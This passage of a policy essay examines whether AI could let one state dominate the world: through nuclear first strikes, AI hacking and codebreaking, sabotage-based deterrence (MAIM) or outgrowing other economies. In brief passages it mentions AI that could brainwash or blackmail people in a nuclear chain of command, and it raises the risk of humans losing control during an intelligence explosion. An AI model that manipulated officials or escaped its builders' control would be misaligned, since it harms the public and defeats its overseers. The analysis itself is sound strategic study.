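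China therefore supports Caplan's expectation that a government without equals is free to stagnate, but gives much less support to the idea that such a government would be secure. Peasant rebels took Beijing in 1644 and ended the Ming dynasty before the Manchus arrived and replaced them. Rebellion had also driven out the preceding Mongol dynasty. The major dynasties after 600 lasted about three centuries at most, and internal revolt helped destroy nearly all of them.

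Each time, the same system returned, with an emperor and officials chosen largely by examination. One of Caplan's readers at Econlib suggested ancient Egypt as proof that a despotic state without outside pressure can last for thousands of years. But Egypt had about thirty dynasties and long periods of division, so it too shows that a form of rule can last far longer than any of the regimes that practise it. This is a discouraging precedent for the subjects of a decaying world dictatorship, because they might be rid of their rulers and get the same kind of government back.

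Imperial China was far from totalitarian. Under the Qing, the last dynasty, one magistrate with a small staff might be responsible for more than 200,000 people, and local landowners and clan elders ran most of daily life. Modern surveillance might have prevented some of the rebellions against imperial rule.

### How few cases there are

Hardly any of this evidence concerns a totalitarian regime at full strength. By Linz and Stepan's criteria, the Soviet Union had stopped being totalitarian long before Gorbachev, and East Germany in 1989 was at most a late, milder example of totalitarianism. Of the regimes in this section that fell, only Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge were clearly totalitarian at the time, and both fell in wars they had provoked. North Korea is the main example of a regime that faced every outside pressure and survived. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule,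 and the table shows only which view each kind of evidence favours.

| Outside pressure | Best evidence that it matters | Best evidence against | View that gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi and Khmer Rouge regimes | No foreign army has overthrown a nuclear-armed government | One well-defended country is enough, if its deterrent keeps working |
| Economic competition | Soviet hard-liners accepted that the country had to retreat, as Brooks and Wohlforth found | North Korea fell much further behind and survived | Caplan's, for a great power that tries to keep up |
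| Emigration | The East German exodus of 1989 set off mass protest, on Hirschman's account | The Wall held for 28 years, and Cuba let its opponents leave | One well-defended country is enough, while the regime controls its border |
| Foreign example, ordinary people | Waves of regime change followed shifts in power, as Gunitsky found | West German television raised support for the East German regime, as Kern and Hainmueller found | One well-defended country is enough |
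| Foreign example, leaders | Soviet and Chinese officials lost confidence after comparing their countries with richer ones | Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland and tightened control | Caplan's, weakly |
| Little outside pressure for long periods | Tokugawa rule lasted over two centuries and fell 15 years after Perry arrived | Chinese dynasties fell to revolts at home | Caplan's from Japan; decay from within from China |

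## Whether AI could give one state military dominance over nuclear-armed rivals

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, one of the nine nuclear-armed countries would have to eliminate the others' second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate with weapons that survive a nuclear attack. AI would have to make this possible before the others could protect themselves.

### Why a big lead in ordinary weapons is not enough

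The political scientist James Fearon explains that nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities even if it is losing on the battlefield, a point he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's army first. Fearon's essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

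Between nuclear powers, a state's size matters much less than it used to, and even North Korea can deter the United States. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal.

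Below that level, better targeting with AI might still let a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed rival would not risk its own cities to defend. Fearon gives the example of China disabling American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this kind of advantage subnuclear dominance. But a state could not take over a nuclear-armed great power this way. Fearon says that would require AI to make possible either a first strike that disarmed the rival or a nearly perfect defence against its weapons.

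### How AI might disarm a nuclear power

In a 2024 series of essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that AI could give one state military dominance over nuclear-armed rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes his claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

The argument begins with a small lead in AI, which an intelligence explosion makes much larger. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Its owner makes 10,000 copies and has them design the next generation. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival that began the same process a year later would start about nine years behind, measured at the old pace.

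The leading state would then have to turn better AI into better military technology. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates what that might mean for submarines. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would advance by 2040 as much as it would have in a century at the earlier pace. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for decades. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, sensing technology would be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

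Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find, and three NATO countries and Russia rely on this for their deterrents. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI might create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide, and might also locate mobile missile launchers on land. In February, Pruet and colleagues thought AI was beginning to show promise in the search for higher-temperature superconductors, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. Superconducting sensors can detect the slight magnetic disturbance of a metal hull, and they would be more practical at sea if they needed less cooling.

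AI might also improve missile defence, so that the attacker could shoot down any missiles it had failed to destroy on the ground or at sea. And it might help the attacker hack the rival's command system or feed it false information. Such a system has many parts to defend. The American system for nuclear command and communications has more than 250 components on land, at sea, in the air and in space, according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute.

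### How reliable a first strike would have to be

Suppose a country has 600 warheads, about as many as China had at the start of 2025. An attacker can neutralise each one with probability $p$, and success or failure against one warhead has no bearing on the others. The chance that none survives is then $p^{600}$:

| Chance of neutralising each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
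|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.9999 | 0.06 | 94% |

An attacker that fails against only one warhead in a thousand would therefore still run a 45% risk that at least one survives. To cut that risk to 1%, it would have to fail against no more than about one in 60,000. A single warhead could destroy the centre of a large city, and *The Manhattan Trap* doubts that the United States would risk even that loss to win a war against China.

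An attacker could reach these figures by combining a first strike with missile defence. If the strike neutralises 99% of the warheads and missile defence stops 90% of the rest, only one in a thousand gets through, as in the middle row of the table. Fearon considers first strikes and missile defence separately and thinks neither could be nearly perfect. But an attacker would use both, so neither would need to be nearly perfect.

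Small arsenals are much more vulnerable than large ones. If an attacker had a 99% chance of neutralising each of North Korea's estimated 50 warheads, it would have a 61% chance of neutralising them all. AI might therefore threaten small nuclear powers long before large ones, which weakens the argument that a backward dictatorship can rely on a few dozen bombs indefinitely.

The assumption of independence makes a great difference to these results. In reality, warheads share submarines, bases and, above all, a chain of command. Suppose that a cyberattack has a chance $c$ of stopping every launch at once. The chance that no warhead gets launched is then:

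$$c + (1-c)\,p^{600}$$

If $c$ is 50% and $p$ is only 0.99, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 0.2% to about 50%. Strategists worry so much about command systems because one common failure in the rival's system would help the attacker far more than better aim.

A single failure can also ruin the whole attack, because the attacker's weapons share sensors and software. Suppose there is a 10% chance that decoys fool the entire sensor network or a software fault spoils the whole operation. Even with a $p$ of 0.9999 the rest of the time, the chance of complete success falls from 94% to 85%. The attacker would also have to guess at these probabilities, since nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's real arsenal.

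### What the defender can do about it

Fearon makes this last point central to his case. A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to all work at the same time, on the first attempt. He cannot see how even a superintelligent adviser could reliably estimate the chance of success, because there would be no data from real attempts. The adviser also could not know some things in advance, such as where a general will send a convoy if the general decides by privately tossing a coin.

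The defender can also make an attack harder, often at little expense. Countries can cut their command systems off from outside networks more strictly than they do now, and protect orders with random codes that exist only on paper. Fearon adds that disabling a command system would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or bring down the government before the system recovered. In the calculation above, $c$ would therefore give the attacker only temporary safety.

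Countries can use decoys to protect submarines and launchers. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, argues that no computer may ever be able to combine data from enough sensors to see through them all. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships.

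AI would help the defender as well as the attacker. The Modern War Institute essay describes a contest between hiders and finders that has gone on since the start of the nuclear age, and predicts that AI will speed it up without settling it. For example, large numbers of uncrewed vessels could imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine, and AI could insert false images into an enemy's satellite data. The essay therefore predicts that any decisive lead would be brief and hard for either side to recognise at the time.

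Missile defence has a similar weakness, since countries can redesign their weapons to get around it. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, apparently partly out of concern about American missile defence. Other weapons change course unpredictably on the way to their targets.

Some countermeasures make it less useful to attack a state's leadership but also make it easier to start a nuclear war by mistake. According to the Modern War Institute essay, Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority downwards if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

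Fearon makes a strong case against any method of disarming a nuclear-armed state that people can currently describe. His case is weaker on speed, because he assumes that a threatened country will notice and respond in time. New submarines take many years to build, and during an intelligence explosion a design could be out of date before the submarine was finished. He would presumably answer that the attacker still has to manufacture sensors and interceptors, put them in place, and train people or machines to use them. That seems right for most of the attacker's options. The defender's best options, such as paper codes, decoys and dispersing weapons, are also among the quickest.

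The other weakness concerns methods that nobody has thought of. Fearon complains that the debate can turn into Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go along. If people may assume AI can do anything that physics allows, there is no defence against it and nothing useful to say about policy. But he admits he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command.

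In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that people asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair argument against certainty, but it gives no reason to think that disarmament is likely, or that the builders of such a system would still control it.

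### Why being first may not be enough

A rival would also have AI of its own. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think, like IAPS, that the size of the gap between the two states' AI matters more than whether one has crossed some threshold. A state whose AI has reached level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. They think supporters of an AI race often imagine instead that AI past a certain threshold would defeat everything weaker, including the generation just before it.

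Rivals could stay close behind the leading state in AI. Catching up may be cheaper than pushing ahead, partly because a follower can train its systems on the outputs of the leader's. Spies can also steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop a determined effort by a capable state. The companies could not reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes.

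A rival that stole the leader's models could still fall behind. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations* article for IAPS notes that China has less computing power on which to run the same models. In a fast intelligence explosion, the rival would also have to keep stealing new models, while the leader would have increasingly capable AI to prevent theft.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that an intelligence explosion might not give a state a decisive advantage, because its government would have to remain in control of its AI. The faster AI systems redesign one another, the less time people have to check what they are building. The scenario most likely to produce a huge lead is therefore also the most likely to end with humans losing control, which might be the worst outcome of all but would not be a human dictatorship.

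They don't regard any of these points as conclusive, but together the points mean that a state has to get far ahead in AI, not just reach some level first. It also has to stop its rivals from copying or sabotaging its work, keep control of the result and turn it into weapons, all before the others have adapted. How large a lead one country could plausibly build depends mostly on economic growth and the spread of technology.

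### What AI did to networks and codes in 2026

As far as is publicly known, AI cannot yet find submarines reliably. Its progress in hacking and codebreaking is much more visible, and both matter for the security of command systems.

The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and the median cost with the newer model was $168. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security tester Irregular reported that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking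 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The December test was easier for the models because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. A nuclear command system has people watching it and, if its owners are careful, few or no connections to outside networks. So these results do not show that AI could stop a nuclear launch. They are better evidence for subnuclear dominance, since power companies and railways run on networks more like the ones in the tests. Progress was also fast, with models going from a small, weakly defended network to the hardest one the institute had in less than eight months.

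AI also found new weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and shows who sent them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

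On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that the two companies' unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up the same move.

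The companies told the US government before anyone else, so for a while one state had early warning about codes that many countries presumably rely on. The argument for AI dominance depends on this kind of secret lead. A government that wanted to use such a discovery would also have had good reason to keep it secret. Pruet and colleagues had warned in February that AI might make important discoveries inside a data centre with almost no sign visible to outsiders.

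But in this case a countermeasure already existed, and other countries can adopt it too. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), had called this an ideal time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because the world was already replacing its old codes. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI would solve all the hard mathematical problems that such codes depend on. Even that would not weaken the random paper codes that Fearon recommends, though it would make them much more necessary. Because the companies named no algorithms, outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect any country's military communications.

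### Whether rivals would strike before it was too late

A state that feared losing its deterrent might act before knowing whether Fearon was right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, even if they are wrong. Such thinking has precedents. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries became established nuclear powers.

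The same paper proposes turning this fear into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation where neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed. Under MAIM, each great power watches the others' AI projects and threatens to disable any that looks like a bid for dominance. A state would begin with spying and secret sabotage, perhaps by having an insider damage the training data. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers are already more or less in this situation, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building them deep underground could take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the work in the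 meantime.

In the IAPS article, Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and gives each a probability. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China threatens sabotage, though the logic would be the same if the roles were reversed.

The first premise is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power, or its government, if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney thinks this is about 70% likely. An intelligence explosion could give the United States a decisive advantage, and China's spies would probably notice the explosion while it was happening. But even superintelligence might not overcome nuclear deterrence, and Chinese officials may consider world domination too speculative to plan for.

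The second premise is that China, if it expects this, will attack and delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney puts the probability at about 60%. China would have little reason to trust American promises once nobody could enforce them, and few governments value anything above their own survival. But an attack on American soil could bring fierce retaliation, and no nuclear power has bombed another's civilian research to stop a technology.

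Finally, the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war, and Delaney also puts the chance of this at about 60%. He thinks the American public would care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. The main doubt is whether the attacks would work, since the United States might choose to continue its AI work if it could do so in fortified or widely scattered data centres.

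Multiplying the three gives the chance that MAIM works:

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$$

The other 75% combines three outcomes and is not the chance that the United States makes an unopposed bid for world domination. In 30% of cases, China never expects to lose its power, possibly because its deterrent still looks safe. In another 28%, China is afraid but does not attack effectively. In the remaining 17%, China attacks and the United States refuses to give way, which is the most dangerous of the four outcomes.

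These are one researcher's judgements. Delaney counts the second premise as true only if attacks cause the delay. If the United States held back for fear of sabotage, that would not count, even though deterrence is most successful when nobody has to carry out the threat, so 25% may be a little low. As he says, the premises also depend on one another. If China expects the United States to hit back hard, it is less likely to attack.

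The pace of AI progress affects every step. Pruet and colleagues compare gradual progress with sudden jumps. If progress is gradual, the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If it comes in sudden jumps, that country has a much stronger reason to attack early, but it may not see the jump coming. MAIM therefore seems to work best in between, when an intelligence explosion takes months or years and rivals have time to notice it.

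Even then, sabotage would probably only delay AI development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that damaging data centres does not stop people from designing better chips and algorithms. These might eventually let a state train a very powerful system without huge facilities that are easy to target. They also worry that if AI companies become good at keeping out hackers and spies, missiles would be the only threat left. A mistaken belief about what was happening inside one data centre could then start a war.

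Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, especially while politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if it became obvious that an intelligence explosion had begun. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and its leaders might see a rival's decisive advantage as a greater danger than those missiles. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the most likely place for such fears to lead to fighting.

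*The Manhattan Trap* argues that people who want their country to build superintelligence first, because they believe it will bring military dominance, should expect rivals to believe this too and to be frightened enough to attack. A state could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could still win. But ignorance among rivals would contradict the idea that states know what superintelligence is worth, secrecy is probably impossible on the necessary scale, and if rivals think they can still win, the race is close enough for the state to lose.

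### Promises that rivals could believe

A leading state might instead try to persuade its rivals that it would not destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could make such a promise credible, and identifies two problems. The first is that states usually keep promises because they would suffer for breaking them, and a state with overwhelming power might suffer little. Other countries could no longer punish it, and it is unclear whether American voters would want to. The second is that a state's intentions can change. Today's leaders may be sincere, but they cannot guarantee what their successors would do, or even what they themselves would do once world domination was within reach.

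The paper therefore also considers ways to prevent domination. Developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the rules governing their AI systems' behavior, or use hardware to limit what the systems can do. In the IAPS article, Delaney suggests that a state's AI could refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and also block any attempt to build a replacement without this rule. He doubts that the United States would want to constrain itself so tightly. Rivals would also need a way to verify that the AI had the rule.

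*Demonstrating Restraint* is more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would use one against them. American promises then only have to make waiting look better than attacking, even if some doubt remains. A totalitarian state would find even this difficult because it has no independent courts or legislature to hold its leader to his word. Other countries would also have more reason to fear its lead than a democracy's, and so more reason to sabotage it.

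The United States and China have started to discuss some of this. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Such a rule could reduce the risk of accidental war, but it would not limit how far ahead either country could get. In the public accounts of the talks, neither side made any promise about how it would use a decisive lead.

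## Whether one country could outgrow all others

A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without disarming anyone if its economy grew until all the others combined were tiny beside it. Tom Davidson explored this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025). The possibility interested him because the leading country would not have to attack anyone or break any international norm. He considered his conclusions tentative, and set aside whether rivals would use force or sabotage to stop the leading country.

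### Why a larger economy might pull away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If they all grow at the same rate, their shares of world output stay fixed. An economy eight times the size of another will still be eight times as large a century later.

Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could break this pattern. A rich country today can build more factories, but it can't quickly produce more people to work in them. Once AI systems and robots can do all the work, the country can use its output to build more of them, which increases output further. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

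He illustrates the idea with an equation for hyperbolic growth:

$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is a country's output at the start, $t$ is the time in years and $k$ is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is $k$ times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose $k$ is 0.001 and two isolated economies start at 60 and 40. The larger one grows by 6% a year at first and the smaller one by 4%:

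| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy is on the same path as the larger one, a little over eight years behind. That delay never changes, but it produces a much larger gap in size once the leader is growing tenfold in 18 months. Davidson gives a similar example that doesn't need the equation. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a country with a 50% larger economy is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubled every two years, 14 years would be seven doublings, and the leader's economy would be 128 times the size of the other country's.

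The equation can't hold forever, because it gives the larger economy infinite output after 16 years and eight months, but the argument only requires that growth become very fast before something stops it. A more serious problem is the assumption that the two economies are isolated. Large economies don't reliably grow faster than small ones today, partly because goods and ideas cross borders easily.

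### How trade reverses the result

If countries trade freely, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. Suppose it cut itself off just as growth began to accelerate, while everyone else went on trading. With the same $k$, and starting sizes of 25 and 75, American output would reach 33 after ten years and the bloc's would reach 300. The American share would fall to 10%, and to about 1% three years later.

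Davidson doubts that the United States could keep trading on terms that raised its share of world output. A country with a quarter of that output would lose more than its partners if it stopped trading with them, so it couldn't demand much. The obvious fair deal would leave every country's share unchanged, and trade has not given the United States a majority of world output in the past hundred years.

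A country with more than half of world output could stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them. Threatening to do so might get it trade terms that preserved its lead.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI could let one country produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's, and if that ratio also rose eightfold, the United States would produce just over 70% of the total. The same calculation gives China about two-thirds. But Britain is a weak precedent, because multiplying a share by eight is much easier from 1% than from 25%. Britain was also the first country to industrialise, and after more than a century of industry it still produced less than a tenth of world output.

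A group of allies could reach half of world output sooner than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5%. Without Canada, they would fall below half. Such a bloc would also contain many governments able to check one another, so its dominance would not in itself be unipolar.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

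No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. If the American government cut off trade, it would have to reproduce decades of foreign engineering.

Davidson replies that a country with over half of world output could bear the loss. If a sudden break cut every country's output by two-thirds, their shares would stay the same and the leader would still outgrow the others. The leader could also separate gradually and accept somewhat slower growth. He expects the sacrifice to be short because an economy that doubles every year, or even every week, soon recovers its losses.

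That depends on when the break comes. In the equation, cutting both economies to a third also cuts their growth rates to a third, so the larger one would need 49.5 years instead of 16.5 to reach a 98% share. The sacrifice is short only if growth is already very fast, and by then other countries have had more time to learn the leader's technology. The leader might also lose more than the others. If its output fell from 60 to 20 while everyone else's fell from 40 to 20, it would no longer be ahead.

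A monopoly supplier could also hold out for better terms. In a later exchange about the essay, Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse the leader's offer, wait six months and work with whoever came second.

### Whether the others would copy the technology

Davidson considers technological diffusion the most serious objection. Copying a technology is usually easier than discovering it. In the twentieth century, Japan and then China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technology. AI has spread in a similar way. When OpenAI announced o1, an early "reasoning" model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time per question. Davidson thinks even this announcement made such systems much easier to reproduce.

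A government would struggle to keep its country's technology at home. Foreigners could train their own models on the outputs of the leading country's models and take apart any robot or chip they got hold of.

American AI companies also have good reasons to sell abroad. AI can supply the thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. Davidson therefore expects these companies to compete for customers such as German manufacturers, who would follow the AI's instructions to build better robots in Germany. Both sides would profit, but the Germans would also learn how to make the robots. That would reduce America's future share of world output without hurting the American seller. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban deals that make Americans richer, and Chinese AI companies might make the sales instead.

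Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* forecast, thinks Davidson overestimates how much technology would spread to other countries. People leak secrets, spy and reverse-engineer products at human speed. If AI made one country's research a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months to understand each new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder. Once AI systems did all the research, no human employee would know the important secrets, so a foreign agency would have nobody to recruit.

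Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as well. A copier starts with clues, such as the product itself, so it isn't obvious why AI would help less with copying than with inventing. Davidson had assumed that other countries would have similar AI, while Kokotajlo meant a period of months or more when only one country had superintelligence. Davidson then accepted that a six-month lead during an intelligence explosion might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each cleverer and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that Germany, using Chinese AI that was six months behind, could well be too slow to catch up. He still expected the burst of software progress to level off, after which Germany would have nearly equal AI and might catch up if the industrial expansion still had years to run.

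In an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, studied published security fixes for the Firefox browser and worked out how to exploit the flaws they fixed (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It built working attacks on six recent versions without human help, for about $1,000 each. This small example of AI copying from clues supports Davidson on software, but a chip factory is far harder to reconstruct because much of the knowledge is in its engineers' heads.

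The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a country can build before its lead in AI runs out. Davidson estimates the world's productive capital (factories, machines, buildings and so on) at roughly $400 trillion. If the United States owns a quarter of that, it would have to triple its stock to match the rest of the world's, even if other countries built nothing in the meantime. He guessed that capital would double about once a year just after AGI, and at that rate tripling would take 19 months. To triple its capital within a six-month lead, the United States would need to double it about every four months.

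Davidson later decided that very fast doubling was more plausible than he first thought, because the AI directing the work would keep improving. Kokotajlo goes further, giving a chance of more than 5% but less than 50% that superintelligent systems could design and build something like self-replicating nanoscale machines within three months. Such machines might allow even a small country to win.

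The winner might be a company rather than a country. If one AI company grew fast enough to outproduce the rest of the world by itself, it would do so wherever it was based. Davidson thinks this is unlikely but surprisingly plausible. If no company could do it alone, the successful ones would need partners, and many of the best partners are foreign. The gains would then stay within one country only if its government restricted trade.

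### What happens after the first split

Davidson also asks whether outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If a hundred people had equal shares of world output, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc.

People sometimes take such risks anyway, as plotters do when they stage a coup. Countries might also use AI to make binding promises not to split again. Davidson finds two other answers more convincing. Members of a bloc may share an ideology, such as democracy, that gives them no reason to turn on one another. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

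A strong government can prevent its provinces from splitting off, but a split in its own ranks is harder to prevent. Once the rest of the world no longer mattered economically, one half of a ruling group could gain a great deal by shutting out the other half.

Forethought's essay concludes that the leading country in AI, whether America or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world. That country would first need more than half of world output, and then a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. Davidson is unsure whether any country would do this. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc extending today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

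Even economic dominance on this scale would not automatically overcome nuclear deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, raised this with Davidson, who agreed he had overlooked it. A country with 99% of world output would presumably find a way to overcome other countries' deterrents eventually. But it would first have to survive the years when its rivals could see what was happening and still do it terrible harm.

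### Resources in space

A country could also get ahead by seizing resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If spacecraft could collect the rest, and raw materials were no obstacle, output might in principle rise about a billionfold. If one country captured nearly all of this energy, today's entire world economy would be negligible by comparison.

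It is unclear whether a country could take so much without already being dominant. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, particularly if other countries understood what was at stake. Its share would then stay the same. It could claim more if the first to arrive had a large advantage, but Davidson leaves open whether they would.

His argument is stronger as an account of how a lead could last. Suppose one country had reached 90% of world output because its technology was far ahead. Eventually it would reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's energy in the meantime, the others would remain behind even with equal technology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it's hard to see who would enforce it against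 a country with 90% of world output.

Outgrowing all other countries would be one way for a totalitarian regime to entrench itself. The regime would no longer have to keep innovating to stay ahead of its neighbours, which would remove the economic side of Caplan's dilemma even if some neighbours remained free.

### Why a dictatorship might find it easier

An open society would find it difficult to do what Davidson describes, because companies want to sell abroad and voters want the income. Many Americans would also object to shutting out friendly democracies and making everyone, including Americans, poorer for the sake of dominance. A small group that had seized power could ignore these objections. In Forethought's analysis, such a group is one of the two actors most likely to try, along with the bloc of American allies.

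Closed regimes have tended to fall behind, but that record may not apply to the leading country Davidson describes. That country has to stop its technology from spreading abroad, whereas hermit states such as North Korea mainly try to keep foreign ideas out. In principle, a dictatorship could keep reading foreign research and buying foreign machines while refusing to sell its best AI.

In practice, it would be hard for the leading country to block exports while continuing to import. Other countries would probably retaliate by withholding their own goods, and a Dutch ban on exporting chipmaking machines would do serious damage. The leading country would also lose what its companies learn from foreign customers who use and adapt their products. To prevent leaks, the regime would have to stop its scientists from publishing, travelling and talking freely, restrictions that badly slowed Soviet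 science.

Closing itself off should harm a regime's research less once AI systems do most of the work, because thousands of them can exchange ideas inside one guarded data centre. Until then, the regime still needs its scientists and suppliers, so closing too early could lose it the lead it was trying to protect. A country that stayed open until it had built AGI, and only then became a dictatorship, would avoid most of this problem. It is therefore more likely to outgrow the world than an old dictatorship that has to catch up first.

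### How far ahead the leaders are now

The United States already has more than half of one important input, AI computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power installed worldwide since 2022 is there, compared with about 10% in China. Davidson's threshold concerns output of every kind, including steel, food and machine tools, and the American share of that is still about a quarter. But the more work AI does, the more a country's share of computing power should determine its share of other output.

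The American lead looks much shorter in the AI models themselves. There is no standard estimate of the gap, but the best substitute is to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and by 3 December a newer Claude model led with 368.

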